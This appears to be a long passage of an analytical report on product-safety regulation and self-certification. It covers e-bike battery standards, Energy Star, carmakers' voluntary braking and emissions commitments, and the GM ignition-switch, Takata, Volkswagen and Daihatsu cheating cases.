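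Even for society as a whole, it isn't clear that a binding rule would be worth its cost. CPSC staff estimated that one would cost about $147 million a year and prevent harm worth $61 million. But the $61 million counts only the fires the agency could identify, and American fire data have no product category for lithium-ion batteries. When the staff assumed that e-bikes were as deadly as e-scooters, the benefit rose to $473 million. The estimates differ so much because nobody has a reliable count of the people that e-bike batteries kill and injure.

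Some fires would still happen if every maker followed the UL standards. CPSC staff found that certified products were less likely to burn, but that the standards had gaps. No standard required protection against a charger with its positive and negative contacts reversed. Riders could also open some battery packs with household tools, and the e-bike standard had no test for charging a battery that was still hot from a ride.

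### New York makes certification compulsory

New York City, where delivery workers depend on e-bikes and many people live in apartment blocks, acted without waiting for a federal rule. Since September 2023 it has banned the sale or rental of e-bikes, e-scooters and their batteries unless an accredited laboratory has certified them to the UL standards.

| Period | Lithium-ion battery fires | Fires in buildings | Deaths |
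|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 (before the law) | 113 | – | 13 |
| All of 2023 | 268 | 178 | 18 |
| 2024 | 277 | 144 | 6 |
| 2026, to about the end of November | More than 400 | – | – |

The annual figures come from the city's fire department (FDNY). The Bronx Times article *Federal e-bike battery safety bill advances after deadly fires in the Bronx* reported those for early 2023 and for 2026.

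Deaths fell from 18 in 2023 to six in 2024, the first full year of compulsory certification, but the drop seems to have started too early for the law to explain much of it. Thirteen of the 2023 deaths came in the first half of the year, before the law took effect, and only five in the second half, most of which was under the new law. The law also covers only new sales, so old batteries remain in people's homes.

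FDNY credits its own safety messages, a $1 million advertising campaign and inspections. Fires in buildings fell by about a fifth while outdoor fires rose from 90 to 133, which fits that account fairly well because the department had been urging riders to keep their bikes outside. Its inspectors also visited 585 e-bike shops in 2024 and issued 426 summonses. Some of these may not have involved uncertified batteries, but the number suggests that many shops would have ignored the rules without inspections.

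The city had more than 400 battery fires in about eleven months of 2026, at least 44% more than in all of 2024. In October, one of them killed four people, including an 11-year-old, in a Bronx apartment block after the family's e-bike battery exploded. Deaths have still probably stayed below their peak. FDNY has counted 46 since 2019, including 30 from 2022 through 2024, which leaves at most 16 for 2025 and 2026 together if the total is up to date. American e-bike sales also grew by about 31% a year between 2018 and 2024, so the city may have many more batteries than it did when the law passed. Without a count of certified and uncertified bikes on the street, it's hard to say how many fires the law has prevented.

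### The federal rule in 2026

CPSC commissioners voted 3–2 on 30 April 2025 to propose a binding battery standard. President Trump then fired the three Democratic commissioners, and the remaining two voted on 13 May to withdraw the proposal, according to CPSC's *Draft Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2025). Senators on the Senate Commerce Committee protested that the proposal had gone unpublished without explanation. In June the three commissioners briefly returned under a court order and revived it, but the agency dropped it again within days, according to Mondaq's *CPSC Takes Another Step To Advance Draft Rule On Lithium-Ion Batteries*.

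By August 2025 Peter Feldman was the only commissioner left at CPSC, which Congress designed to have five. The White House had also proposed abolishing it as an independent agency and moving its work to the health department. CPSC was already small, with roughly 500 staff overseeing thousands of kinds of product. Feldman sent the battery proposal to the White House for review, and CPSC published it in June 2026, almost 14 months after the vote. Feldman (2026), in *Statement of Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman*, blamed persistent quality problems with imported batteries, particularly Chinese ones.

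Separately, the Senate unanimously passed a bill on lithium-ion battery safety standards on 19 November 2026, after the House approved it 365 to 42 in April 2025, and at the end of November it was waiting for Trump's signature, according to Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Federal lithium-ion battery safety standards bill one step closer to passage* (2026). The bill would give CPSC 180 days to issue a final rule.

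The bill and the agency's proposal differ on who would write the rule. CPSC wants to add protections that the UL standards lack. Keller and Heckman's *CPSC Withdraws Lithium-Ion Battery Rulemaking* explains that the bill, as the House passed it, would make the three UL standards law unchanged. UA.News' *US Congress approves e-bike battery safety bill* reports that later UL revisions would generally become federal law 180 days after CPSC received notice of them, unless it decided that they did not improve safety. Committees that include manufacturers would then write federal law by default. This would be faster than ordinary rulemaking, in which CPSC took well over a year just to publish a proposal, but the agency has already concluded that the unmodified standards are inadequate.

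A federal rule could also override some state and local battery requirements, according to National Law Review's *Electric Scooters and e-Bikes*. New York might then have to rely on a federal regulator with far fewer inspectors per shop than the city's fire department has.

### When the maker's word is enough

A burning battery is easy to notice, but a refrigerator that uses more electricity than its maker claims adds only a little to the owner's bill. Even a well-known brand can therefore profit from a false claim about energy use.

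Energy Star, the US government's label for energy-efficient products, long depended on such claims. For *Energy Star Program* (2010), investigators at the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, set up four fake manufacturers with websites and rented mailboxes. All four became Energy Star partners. The investigators then submitted 20 invented products. The programme approved 15, rejected two and had not responded on the other three when the test ended.

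The approved products included a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator and an "air room cleaner", which the investigators had made by attaching a feather duster and fly strips to a space heater. A computer monitor won approval within 30 minutes. Real companies found two of the fake firms on the list of Energy Star partners and contacted them to buy their products.

Energy Star required independent verification for only four of the 20 products. Verification worked for two of them, where Energy Star chose the firm that did the checking. For another, the investigators got around the requirement by certifying the product themselves as meeting a safety standard for ozone.

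GAO tested how easily a determined liar could get the label. It didn't measure how many real manufacturers lied or examine the checks on products already in shops. Officials told GAO that companies tested and reported one another's products, and this sometimes happened. Complaints from competitors led to a 2008 agreement between LG and the Department of Energy over how to test certain refrigerators. But a rival has little reason to spend money on testing a small competitor. In 2007, the Environmental Protection Agency's inspector general had found no evidence that self-certification was effective.

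The agency changed the system soon afterwards. From 2011, manufacturers needed results from a recognised laboratory and approval from an independent certifier before they could use the label. Certifiers also had to retest a share of the approved models every year.

Europe still lets makers of most electrical goods declare their own compliance and apply the CE mark. The testing industry's trade body, now called the TIC Council, has published surveys in which about 17% of self-declared electrical products had dangerous faults, compared with fewer than 1% of products certified by an outside laboratory. Its members earn money from certification and would gain if governments made it compulsory. The comparison may also be unfair because careful makers are more likely to pay for a certificate, and their products might have been safer anyway.

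Government tests support the same conclusion, though inspectors tend to pick goods they already suspect. In 2021 and 2022 Britain's Office for Product Safety and Standards tested goods from third-party sellers on online marketplaces, and about four in five failed. That figure isn't a fair estimate for CE-marked products in general, but it shows how bad the worst part of the market can be when sellers abroad expect nobody to check. More than a decade earlier, American workplace regulators had considered accepting makers' own declarations for electrical equipment, as Europe does, at the European Commission's request. They refused in 2010, and they still require a recognised laboratory to certify most such equipment.

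## Did carmakers keep their voluntary safety commitments?

Carmakers have kept two of their three best-known voluntary commitments. They fitted automatic emergency braking (AEB) to nearly all new American cars, and they lowered the front ends of SUVs and pickups to reduce damage to the cars they hit. In Europe, they missed a carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions target they had agreed to in 1998, and the EU replaced it with a law.

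### The 2016 braking commitment

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) uses radar, cameras or lasers to detect an imminent crash, warns the driver, and applies the brakes if the driver does not react in time. In September 2015 NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, challenged the industry to make AEB standard. According to IIHS (2016), twenty carmakers with more than 99% of the US market agreed the following March to fit it to virtually all vehicles of up to 8,500 pounds from September 2022, and to those between 8,501 and 10,000 pounds from September 2025.

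Each company made its commitment on automatic emergency braking in a separate letter, with no penalty for breaking it. NHTSA's *Docket Submission of Commitments to Advancing Automatic Emergency Braking Technology* (Beuse, 2016) put the letters on the public record. Audi's and BMW's letters define "substantially all" vehicles as 95% of those made for the US market in the 12 months from the start date. A carmaker could exclude police cars and models close to a redesign from the count, and could wait until 2024 to include the technology in cars with manual gearboxes.

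The braking test was easy. Each car drove at a stationary target several times at 12 mph and several times at about 25 mph. It passed if the system cut its speed by an average of 10 mph in either set of runs, or 5 mph in both. A car could therefore pass even if it hit the target at 15 mph instead of 25. That crash has a little over a third of the energy of one at 25 mph, enough of a reduction to prevent some neck injuries. The test did not include pedestrians.

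The makers certified their own systems and reported each year what share of their vehicles complied. NHTSA and IIHS published the results by company, and Consumer Reports, the product-testing organisation, helped to monitor compliance. But a company could stop reporting once it reached 95%, so a later decline could go unnoticed.

### Who finished early and who finished late

The table shows the percentage of light vehicles that met the commitment in selected production years, each ending on 31 August. The figures come from NHTSA, IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020), Auto Dealer Today's *Two More Automakers Cross Finish Line in Race to Fulfill Automatic Braking* (2021) and Automotive Fleet's *Automakers Fulfill Autobrake Pledge for Light-Duty Vehicles*.

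| Maker | 2017 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota | 56 | 92 | 97 | – | Over 95 |
| Honda | 30 | 86 | 94 | Over 95 | 100 |
| Ford | 1 | 65 | 91 | Over 95 | 98 |
| Kia | 11 | 59 | 75 | 89 | 100 |
| Mitsubishi | 3 | 5 | 39 | 92 | 100 |
| Porsche | 0 | 38 | 55 | Under 67 | 96 |
| Maserati | 30 | 69 | 48 | 72 | 96 |
| General Motors (GM) | 20 | 29 | 47 | Under 67 | 98 |
| Stellantis (formerly Fiat Chrysler) | 6 | 10 | 14 | 43 | 96 |
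| Jaguar Land Rover | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 99 |

Tesla, Volvo, Audi and Mercedes-Benz had finished by 2019, three years early. Ten makers had finished by 2020 and 12 by 2021. The last five (GM, Kia, Jaguar Land Rover, Maserati and Porsche) finished only in the final year.

Some of the early finishers would probably have fitted AEB anyway, so the best evidence that the commitment had an effect comes from the slowest companies. Fiat Chrysler had equipped only 14% of its vehicles by 2020, and IIHS and Consumer Reports had publicly named it as one of the companies furthest behind. Two years later it had passed 95%. The commitment had no interim targets, so waiting did not break it, but the timing suggests that the company was working to the deadline. Falling sensor prices and the normal cycle of redesigns may explain part of the increase.

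A carmaker could score low even if its cars had AEB. Jaguar Land Rover scored zero in 2020, although AEB was standard on all its 2021 models, because it had not reported that its systems met the commitment's requirements.

### What it cost, and who wanted it

When a driver runs into the car in front, the driver and the driver's insurer normally pay. The carmaker pays almost nothing, so fear of lawsuits gave it little reason to install AEB. Buyers did have a reason to want it, because it helps them avoid neck injuries, damage to their car and insurance claims. IIHS also made good front crash prevention a condition of its safety awards, which carmakers use in advertising. By 2020 IIHS thought carmakers increasingly understood that customers expected AEB on any new car.

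The cost per car was probably modest, since the same camera and radar can also run features such as adaptive cruise control. NHTSA later estimated that even its much stricter 2024 standard would add only about $23 per vehicle, mostly because the hardware was already there. Carmakers objected that the agency had not fully counted the costs. They had typically sold AEB as an option, so making it standard also cost them the profit from those sales. The size of that loss isn't public, but it would have been largest for makers that sold AEB only with expensive packages.

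### The heavier vehicles

Carmakers did much worse for years on big pickups and vans, although a heavier vehicle does more damage to whatever it hits. Five makers sold vehicles between 8,501 and 10,000 pounds in the United States.

| Maker | 2020 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | 62% | 78% | Not all |
| Fiat Chrysler / Stellantis | 11% | 47% | 100% |
| Nissan | 9% | 100% | 100% |
| Mercedes-Benz | 0% | 100% | 100% |
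| GM | 0% | 6% | Not all |

All five carmakers met the 2025 deadline, which covered production up to August 2026, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). The commitment required automatic emergency braking (AEB) on 95% of a maker's vehicles up to 10,000 pounds, with no separate target for the heavier vehicles in that range. A maker that sold enough light vehicles could therefore comply while leaving AEB off almost all its heavier ones. GM already met the combined target in 2023 with AEB on 98% of its light vehicles and only 6% of its heavier ones, which implies that the heavier ones were no more than about 4% of its total.

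The buyers of work vans are often businesses that choose on price and do not drive the vans themselves, so they may be less willing to pay for AEB than a family buying an SUV. IIHS (2026) published its first crash-avoidance ratings for commercial vehicles in October. Of the 11 cargo vans and large pickups in the vehicle-to-vehicle test, only the Mercedes-Benz Sprinter 2500 earned a good rating and nine were marginal or poor, according to CollisionWeek's *Cargo Vans and Work Pickups Lag in First IIHS Commercial Vehicle Crash* (2026). The GMC Savana 2500, a GM van, warned the driver but did not slow down, and even the warning was optional, according to WTKR's *Study finds some commercial vehicles struggle to prevent crashes*. These tests are much harder than the commitment's, and the commitment did not cover the pickups because they were over 10,000 pounds. The Savana appears to be within the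 weight limit, though, so it is a good example of what the 95% average allowed.

### How many crashes did it prevent?

In 2016, IIHS estimated that the commitment would prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries over the three years that NHTSA thought it would save compared with regulation. That estimate assumed a 40% reduction in rear-end crashes. IIHS later expected the commitment to prevent 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries by 2025, based on its own research showing that forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking (AEB) together cut rear-end crashes by half.

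The larger figure, 42,000 crashes, is a forecast that IIHS repeated unchanged from 2020 to 2023 while the slower carmakers were catching up. The higher success rate explains only part of the increase, since moving from 40% to 50% would raise 28,000 crashes to 35,000. IIHS must have changed other assumptions, perhaps about how quickly carmakers would act. The result also depends heavily on how many cars would have had AEB without the commitment. American police record around two million rear-end crashes a year, so even 42,000 over several years is a small share.

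The evidence that AEB works is much stronger. An IIHS analysis of 160,000 crashes found that it cut rear-end crashes between passenger vehicles by 53%, according to Golden's *IIHS, Consumer Reports* (2023), an article for Cars.com. The reduction was 38% when the vehicle in front was a larger truck and 41% when it was a motorcycle, neither of which the commitment's test used as a target.

### The binding standard

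In November 2021 Congress ordered the Department of Transportation to write a binding rule on automatic emergency braking (AEB). NHTSA issued it in May 2024 as Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127.

| | 2016 commitment | FMVSS 127 |
|---|---|---|
| Top test speed | 25 mph | 62 mph |
| To pass | Cut speed by 10 mph in one test or 5 mph in both | Avoid the vehicle ahead completely |
| Pedestrians | Not covered | Must avoid them, in daylight and darkness |
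| Vehicles | 95% of each maker's output, with exemptions | All new vehicles up to 10,000 pounds |
| Start | September 2022 and September 2025 | September 2029 (NHTSA has proposed 2031) |
| If a maker fails | Bad publicity | It may not sell the vehicle |

The system must also brake on the road for vehicles at up to 90 mph and for pedestrians at up to about 45 mph, and the rule includes two tests to check that it doesn't brake when nothing is there. NHTSA expected the standard to save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

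The industry kept its 2016 commitment but fought this rule. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, asked NHTSA to allow low-speed contact in the tests and more than one attempt at each. It argued that only one of the 2023 models NHTSA tested could avoid contact in every scenario, and that even that car failed some runs at the hardest setting. It also said the tested cars proved little because their makers had designed them only to meet the 2016 commitment.

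NHTSA (2024) rejected these requests. It replied that the successful car cost less than the market average and that its maker had not designed it for the new rule. It also cited IIHS tests at about 43 mph, in which the share of vehicles that avoided a stationary target every time rose from 10% to 56% between the 2023 and 2024 model years. This fast improvement suggests that many makers could have done better than the commitment required but had not tried to before IIHS introduced a harder test.

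The rule has stalled since then:

- On 17 January 2025 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation asked a federal appeals court to review the standard. The court put the case on hold in February, at the new administration's request.
- NHTSA (2025) delayed the effective date of its November 2024 amendments to 20 March 2025, but the 2029 compliance deadline stayed.
- In September 2025 the agency said it planned to give makers two more years. It also delayed a tougher version of its five-star ratings by a year after the industry asked for more time, according to The Spokesman-Review's *NHTSA delays new car rating updates for one year at industry request*.
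- On 24 November 2026 it formally proposed moving the deadline for large makers to September 2031, in NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The proposal is open to public comment.

NHTSA now says automatic emergency braking (AEB) has not progressed as much as the agency expected. Its preliminary tests of 2025 models found problems at high speed and in low light. Land Line's *NHTSA* quotes the agency's concern that makers might be unable to certify some vehicles, which would then be illegal to sell. Safety campaigners and insurers disagree. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary because makers had more than five years to prepare and about 90% of new cars already have some form of AEB.

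That 90% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of those systems only had to pass the 25 mph test. The agency's case is also hard to reconcile with its own 2024 analysis. If its estimate of 360 lives saved a year is right, two years' worth of cars built to a lower standard could lead to around 700 more deaths over the time they are on the road. The actual number should be smaller, because many carmakers will improve their systems anyway.

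### Did the promise speed up braking or delay a better rule?

In 2016, NHTSA argued that the commitment would be faster than a rule. It thought the earliest realistic date for a rule was 2025, three years after the carmakers' deadline. The actual rule will come into force in 2029 at the earliest, seven years after that deadline.

Critics say the rule is so late partly because of the commitment. Early in 2016 Consumer Watchdog and two veteran car-safety campaigners, Joan Claybrook and Clarence Ditlow, petitioned NHTSA to make AEB compulsory. The agency refused in January 2017, citing the voluntary commitment as one of its reasons. It proposed no rule for light vehicles until 2023, after Congress had required one. The commitment letters left NHTSA free to regulate, so the carmakers had no written promise of a delay, but the agency's officials may have had less reason to hurry.

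The 2029 deadline falls almost eight years after the 2021 law. If NHTSA had begun in March 2016 and taken as long, a rule would have applied from roughly the start of 2024. Buyers would have waited a little longer for basic AEB than they did under the commitment, but carmakers would have had to meet a binding standard at least five years earlier than they now will.

An earlier rule might have been weak, however, because few cars in 2016 could avoid a pedestrian in the dark and NHTSA has to show that a standard is practicable. The agency could have written a rule close to the commitment's test and then taken years to update it. The commitment probably got low-speed automatic braking into cars sooner, especially at the companies that finished last, but it probably also delayed a rule on pedestrians and highway speeds. IIHS filled some of that gap by rating pedestrian braking from 2019, which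 gave carmakers a commercial reason to go beyond their commitment.

### SUVs that hit cars

Buyers who pay for automatic emergency braking get some of the benefit. The carmakers' 2003 commitment on crash compatibility is a harder test of voluntary standards, because much of it protected people in other cars. In a collision, the stiff front rails of an SUV or pickup could ride over a car's rails and crush its passenger compartment. NHTSA had made the problem a priority that year, so carmakers had reason to expect a rule.

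Carmakers working with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety promised that by September 2009 the front structures of their SUVs and pickups of up to 8,500 pounds would line up with those on cars. At least half of the main energy-absorbing structure had to overlap a zone 16 to 20 inches above the ground, or the maker had to add a second structure lower down. They also promised better head protection in side impacts, which mostly meant side airbags. Makers reported their own compliance, as they later did with automatic emergency braking, and had largely met the target by the deadline.

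IIHS researchers estimated in 2008 that the lower structures cut the risk of death for belted car drivers by 19% in head-on crashes with SUVs and pickups. NHTSA later estimated the reduction at about 8%. IIHS also found that SUVs were 132% more likely than cars to kill the driver of the other car in 1989–92, but only 28% more likely by 2013–16. Side airbags and stronger cars account for some of that drop. Pickups improved little and were still about two and a half times as likely as cars to kill the other driver.

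Few buyers would pay extra for a truck that does less harm to people in other vehicles. Carmakers probably kept this promise because it was cheap. Lowering a rail adds little cost when a truck is being redesigned anyway, and buyers won't notice the change. All the main manufacturers had also agreed, so none lost sales to a rival that refused. Side airbags cost more, but they protect the buyer, and NHTSA made a tougher side-impact test binding in 2007.

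### Europe's missed CO2 target

In 1998 the European carmakers' association, ACEA, promised the European Commission that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of CO2 per kilometre by 2008, down from about 186 in 1995. Japanese and Korean makers made similar promises for 2009. The Commission said it would propose a law if they failed.

The average for all new cars was still about 154 grams in 2008, so the industry had made roughly 70% of the promised cut. Much of that reduction came from buyers switching to diesel. Meanwhile, cars became heavier and more powerful, which offset part of the gain from better engines.

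Compliance here was expensive. When the Commission proposed a limit of 130 grams, it expected this to add roughly €1,300 to the price of an average car. Buyers would save on fuel, but many give little weight to savings years away, and none benefits noticeably from a slightly cooler climate. The target also applied to the association as a whole, so each company could leave the expensive work to its rivals. Under the American braking commitment, each company had its own target and its score was published.

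The EU law of 2009 gave each carmaker its own limit on average CO2 emissions, adjusted for the weight of its cars, and added fines for exceeding it. A company 10 grams per kilometre over its limit would owe about €710 for every car it sold. Average emissions from new cars reached the 130-gram target in 2013, two years before the limit applied in full, and fell to about 120 grams by 2015.

Official figures overstate how much the law achieved, because it based fines on laboratory test results. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that real fuel use exceeded the official figure by about 9% in 2001 and 42% in 2015. Makers widened the gap mostly by legal means, such as preparing test cars to roll more easily. If those estimates are right, average emissions on the road fell by only around 8%, from about 185 grams of CO2 per kilometre in 2001 to about 170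 in 2015, while the official average fell by almost 30%.

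## Why did self-certification miss hidden defects and cheating in cars?

European carmakers understated their CO2 emissions mostly by legal means, but three other companies broke the law. General Motors (GM) sold cars with an ignition switch weaker than its own specification and, once it understood the danger, hid it from the regulator. Takata, a Japanese supplier, sent carmakers false test results for its airbags. Volkswagen wrote software to cheat American emissions tests. Regulators took about seven years to catch Volkswagen and more than a decade to learn the truth about the other two, although employees at all three companies had known of the failures from the start.

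### What the regulators see

An American carmaker can certify a car using crash tests, simulations or engineering judgement. It attaches a label to each car declaring that the car meets the federal safety standards, and it does not have to send NHTSA its results. The agency buys a sample of new cars each year and pays outside laboratories to test them against some of the standards. If a car fails, NHTSA asks the maker for the evidence behind the label, and the maker may have to recall every car of that type.

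Sample testing works best for faults that can be found on a new car. The 2016 braking commitment was easy to police because anyone could buy a car and test whether it braked. Sample testing does little about a car that meets every standard and is still dangerous. For example, no federal standard set how stiff an ignition switch had to be. To find such defects, NHTSA relies on drivers' complaints, on the figures that makers must send it about deaths and injuries, and on makers reporting their own mistakes. Some makers have not reported everything they should. Honda admitted in 2014 that it had failed to report 1,729 claims of death or injury over 11 years, and it was fined $70 million.

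A carmaker must tell NHTSA within five working days of determining that a car has a safety defect. Congress set no criminal penalty for failing to do so, as prosecutors noted in the settlement papers filed with the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015), which sought forfeiture of GM's money. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges only if the company also breaks another law, such as the one against fraud.

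The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which certifies exhaust emissions before sale, requires a new application for every model year and every group of similar vehicles. The maker must submit test results and describe any device that changes how the emission controls work. The EPA refuses to certify a car with a "defeat device", which weakens the controls in normal driving without a good technical reason, but the agency can only assess the devices it knows about.

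### GM's ignition switch

An ignition switch has to be stiff enough that a knock on the key does not turn the engine off. GM required a twisting force of at least 15 newton-centimetres, about what a 1.5-kilogram weight exerts one centimetre from the pivot. Early versions repeatedly failed tests by GM's supplier, Delphi, in 2001 and 2002. Every set of samples tested in January 2002 fell short (Fortune, 2014), and the following month a Delphi engineer reported a figure as low as 9.5 newton-centimetres (Electronic Design, *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect*).

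Ray DeGiorgio, the GM engineer responsible for the part, had also been struggling with its electrical faults. Delphi warned him that a stiffer mechanism could strain other components, raise costs and delay production. He wrote that he was "tired of the switch from hell" and told Delphi to keep the existing design. The switch went on sale in the Saturn Ion in 2002 and the Chevrolet Cobalt in 2004.

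When the key slipped, the engine cut out, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags lost the power they needed to inflate in a crash. In June 2005 two GM safety executives drove a Cobalt and found that a driver's knee could easily turn the car off. GM's engineers nevertheless decided that stalling was not a safety problem. A few months earlier they had closed an inquiry into possible fixes, including a stiffer switch and a new key, because none was "an acceptable business case". Replacing the slot in the key's head with a hole would have cost less than a dollar a car and prevented many of the shutoffs.

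Instead, GM sent dealers a bulletin and offered complaining customers a plastic insert for the key. The manager in charge of the bulletin's wording left out "stall", the word customers were most likely to use, to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention. Only about 430 customers received the insert in nine years.

In April 2006 DeGiorgio approved a stiffer switch for new cars but kept the old part number, so nobody could tell the two versions apart without opening them. GM's investigators later spent months trying to work out why the airbags failed only in older cars. When one of them asked DeGiorgio in 2012 whether anything relevant had changed, he said no.

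How many people at GM knew is partly in dispute. Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, interviewed more than 230 people in an investigation for GM's board, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM's fatal ignition switch flaws*. Automotive News Europe's *Blame for 'switch from hell' falls heavily on one GM engineer* (2014) reports that he found no evidence that anyone except DeGiorgio knew at the time that the switch was below specification, and that he wrote that DeGiorgio had told no one about the 2006 change. But a year later GM admitted to prosecutors that it had documented the change internally, that other engineers were aware of it, and that some employees had understood by 2001 that the airbags would not work with the ignition off. Valukas was one of GM's lawyers in the settlement, which is a reason to give more weight to the prosecutors' version.

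GM's lawyers noticed the pattern through lawsuits before its safety investigators acted on it. In March 2012 GM engineers went to a scrapyard and used fishing scales from a bait shop to measure the force needed to turn the keys of old Cobalts, and better equipment confirmed the result in May. But GM's procedures required a committee of three vice-presidents to decide that a defect existed before anyone could report it. Staff held the ignition switch back from GM's committees for about 20 months while they worked on an affordable repair, a supply of parts and a full explanation for NHTSA. In October 2012 GM managers told NHTSA that the company's recall process worked promptly. Meanwhile, dealers sold used cars with GM certificates that covered the ignition system.

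An expert working for the family of a woman killed in Georgia found the cause by X-raying an old switch and a newer one. In April 2013 the family's lawyer showed DeGiorgio that the parts inside were different. GM still waited until February 2014 to begin its recall, which eventually covered 2.59 million cars.

NHTSA missed the defect too. In 2007 it asked GM about Cobalt airbags, and an Indiana University report on a fatal crash linked the airbags' failure to the key's position. A NHTSA panel still rejected a staff proposal for a formal investigation.

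GM has acknowledged 15 deaths, counting only crashes in which the switch may have stopped the front airbags from inflating. Bloomberg (2015) put the number at 124 or more. The higher figure matches the number of death claims that the administrator of GM's compensation fund accepted under a looser test.

### Takata's test reports

Carmakers usually buy their airbags from specialists. By 2015 Takata was the second-largest of these, with more than a fifth of world sales. Each carmaker set its own requirements for the inflator, the metal canister in which a chemical burns to fill the bag with gas. Takata tested its inflators and sent the results to the carmakers, which relied on them when deciding what to buy. So when a carmaker certified its own car, it was in effect also relying on its supplier to certify itself.

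Takata used ammonium nitrate, an unstable compound, as the propellant in its airbag inflators. If the propellant burns too fast, the inflator's canister bursts and throws metal fragments at the people in the car. In its *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* with the U.S. Department of Justice, Takata admitted that it knew from about 2000 that some of the inflators missed the carmakers' specifications and that some had ruptured in tests. Three executives routinely discussed removing or changing bad results, which they called "XX-ing" the data. In 2005 one of them wrote that they had "no choice". He may have meant the schedule, because the tests were failing when Takata faced what it later described as "immovable production deadlines".

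People inside Takata knew about the cheating. The executives discussed it by email, and employees complained to senior managers at the American subsidiary about the integrity of the data. A compliance committee and a whistleblower hotline, both set up around 2006, did not stop it. Senior executives knew by 2009 that Takata had sent false results to at least one carmaker, but they disciplined nobody until 2015, and some of the people most involved were promoted.

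A safer inflator would probably have cost only a little more. Former scientists at Autoliv, a rival supplier, told the New York Times in 2016 that they had refused to use ammonium nitrate because it was too dangerous, and that GM had chosen Takata's cheaper product to save a few dollars per airbag. The scientists had a reason to criticise a competitor. Still, the carmakers had the money and engineers to test a sample of inflators themselves, and the unusually low price was a reason to do so.

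Honda began recalling Takata airbags in 2008, after inflators had burst on the road. Takata kept withholding test results, including ruptures, from its customers. The wider scandal became public in 2014, when former employees talked to journalists. In November 2015, Honda dropped Takata as a supplier of front driver inflators after reviewing Takata's records and finding signs of manipulated data.

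With honest reports, carmakers would have learned that some inflators had already ruptured in the laboratory, and Takata admitted that the carmakers would then have demanded a solution or refused to fit them. This might not have prevented every death, because the inflators mostly burst after years of heat and humidity had damaged the propellant, and a test of a new inflator might not reveal that risk. The airbags had killed at least 17 people worldwide by February 2017, according to Bloomberg's *Takata's guilty plea accepted for deadly air bag fraud* (2017). NHTSA has since confirmed 28 deaths in the United States alone.

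### Volkswagen's software

Volkswagen wanted to sell many more diesel cars in the United States, but a much stricter limit on nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that irritate the lungs and help to form smog, applied there from 2007. In 2006 the managers of its diesel project realised that they could not build a car that both met the limit and appealed to enough buyers. Instead, their engineers wrote software to recognise the official test.

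The emissions test was predictable because a technician runs the car on rollers through a sequence of speeds that the EPA has published in advance. When Volkswagen's software detected that sequence, it turned the emission controls up and the car passed. On the road it turned them down, and the car emitted up to 35 times the permitted amount of NOx, according to the Volkswagen plea agreement on the U.S. Department of Justice website.

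Compliance would have cost Volkswagen mostly in lost sales. The larger engines cleaned their exhaust with AdBlue, a mixture of urea and water. Using enough of it would have required more frequent services and a bigger tank, which would have reduced boot space. In the earlier inequality, the profit given up (g) probably mattered more than the cost of the parts (c), which makes this a clearer example of a profitable harm than GM's switch.

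Engineers objected several times. In November 2006 some of them explained the software to the head of engine development for the Volkswagen brand, who in substance told them to go ahead and not get caught. In 2012 exhaust parts began to fail in customers' cars, and the engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put too much strain on the hardware. Two senior managers told them to destroy the document they had used to explain this. Volkswagen then changed the software to check whether the driver was turning the steering wheel, which does not happen during a test on rollers. The company installed the new version in customers' cars through a routine update, which it told them was an improvement.

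Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference in 2014 by measuring cars' emissions on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation paid for the study, expecting to find that diesels sold in America were cleaner than those in Europe. Two of the three cars tested, both Volkswagens, emitted up to about 40 times the limit.

The California Air Resources Board, which certifies cars for that state, then questioned Volkswagen for more than a year. Employees blamed driving patterns and technical faults, and offered repairs they knew would not fix the cause. The regulators made progress when they threatened to withhold approval for the 2016 models. On 19 August 2015 a Volkswagen employee ignored his superiors' instructions and told the regulators that some cars treated their exhaust differently during tests. By the time the company formally admitted the cheating two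 weeks later, several employees had begun deleting files.

The EPA's certificate rested on false data, but it helped end the fraud because regulators could stop the next year's cars from going on sale. NHTSA has no equivalent power over a new model. The EPA had reason to expect this kind of cheating. In 1998 it had settled with makers of heavy truck engines over software that weakened their emission controls on the highway, yet it kept testing cars mainly in the laboratory. American regulators added road tests for cars after the scandal, and the EU made them part of type approval from 2017.

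### Daihatsu and other Japanese makers

Japan uses type approval, but the authorities rely heavily on tests the maker runs, and the maker can cheat on those too. In April 2023 Daihatsu, Toyota's small-car subsidiary, disclosed after a whistleblower's tip that it had tampered with the door linings of cars in side-collision tests. It then hired an outside committee chaired by a former president of the Tokyo District Court.

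In December the committee reported 174 further irregularities, affecting three engines and 64 models, including 22 sold by Toyota. In some cases Daihatsu had tested airbags with a different control unit from the one in the cars it sold. The oldest case was from 1989, and cases became more common from 2014, according to Fortune (2023). Daihatsu stopped shipping all its current models in Japan and abroad.

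The committee blamed "an excessively tight and rigid development schedule", as quoted in AFP's *Toyota subsidiary to halt all shipments over rigged safety tests*. Every crash test destroys a car, so managers pressed employees to pass on the first try. Executives rarely visited the test sites, according to GoAuto's *Safety standards falsified at Daihatsu*, and may not have known how staff were meeting the deadlines.

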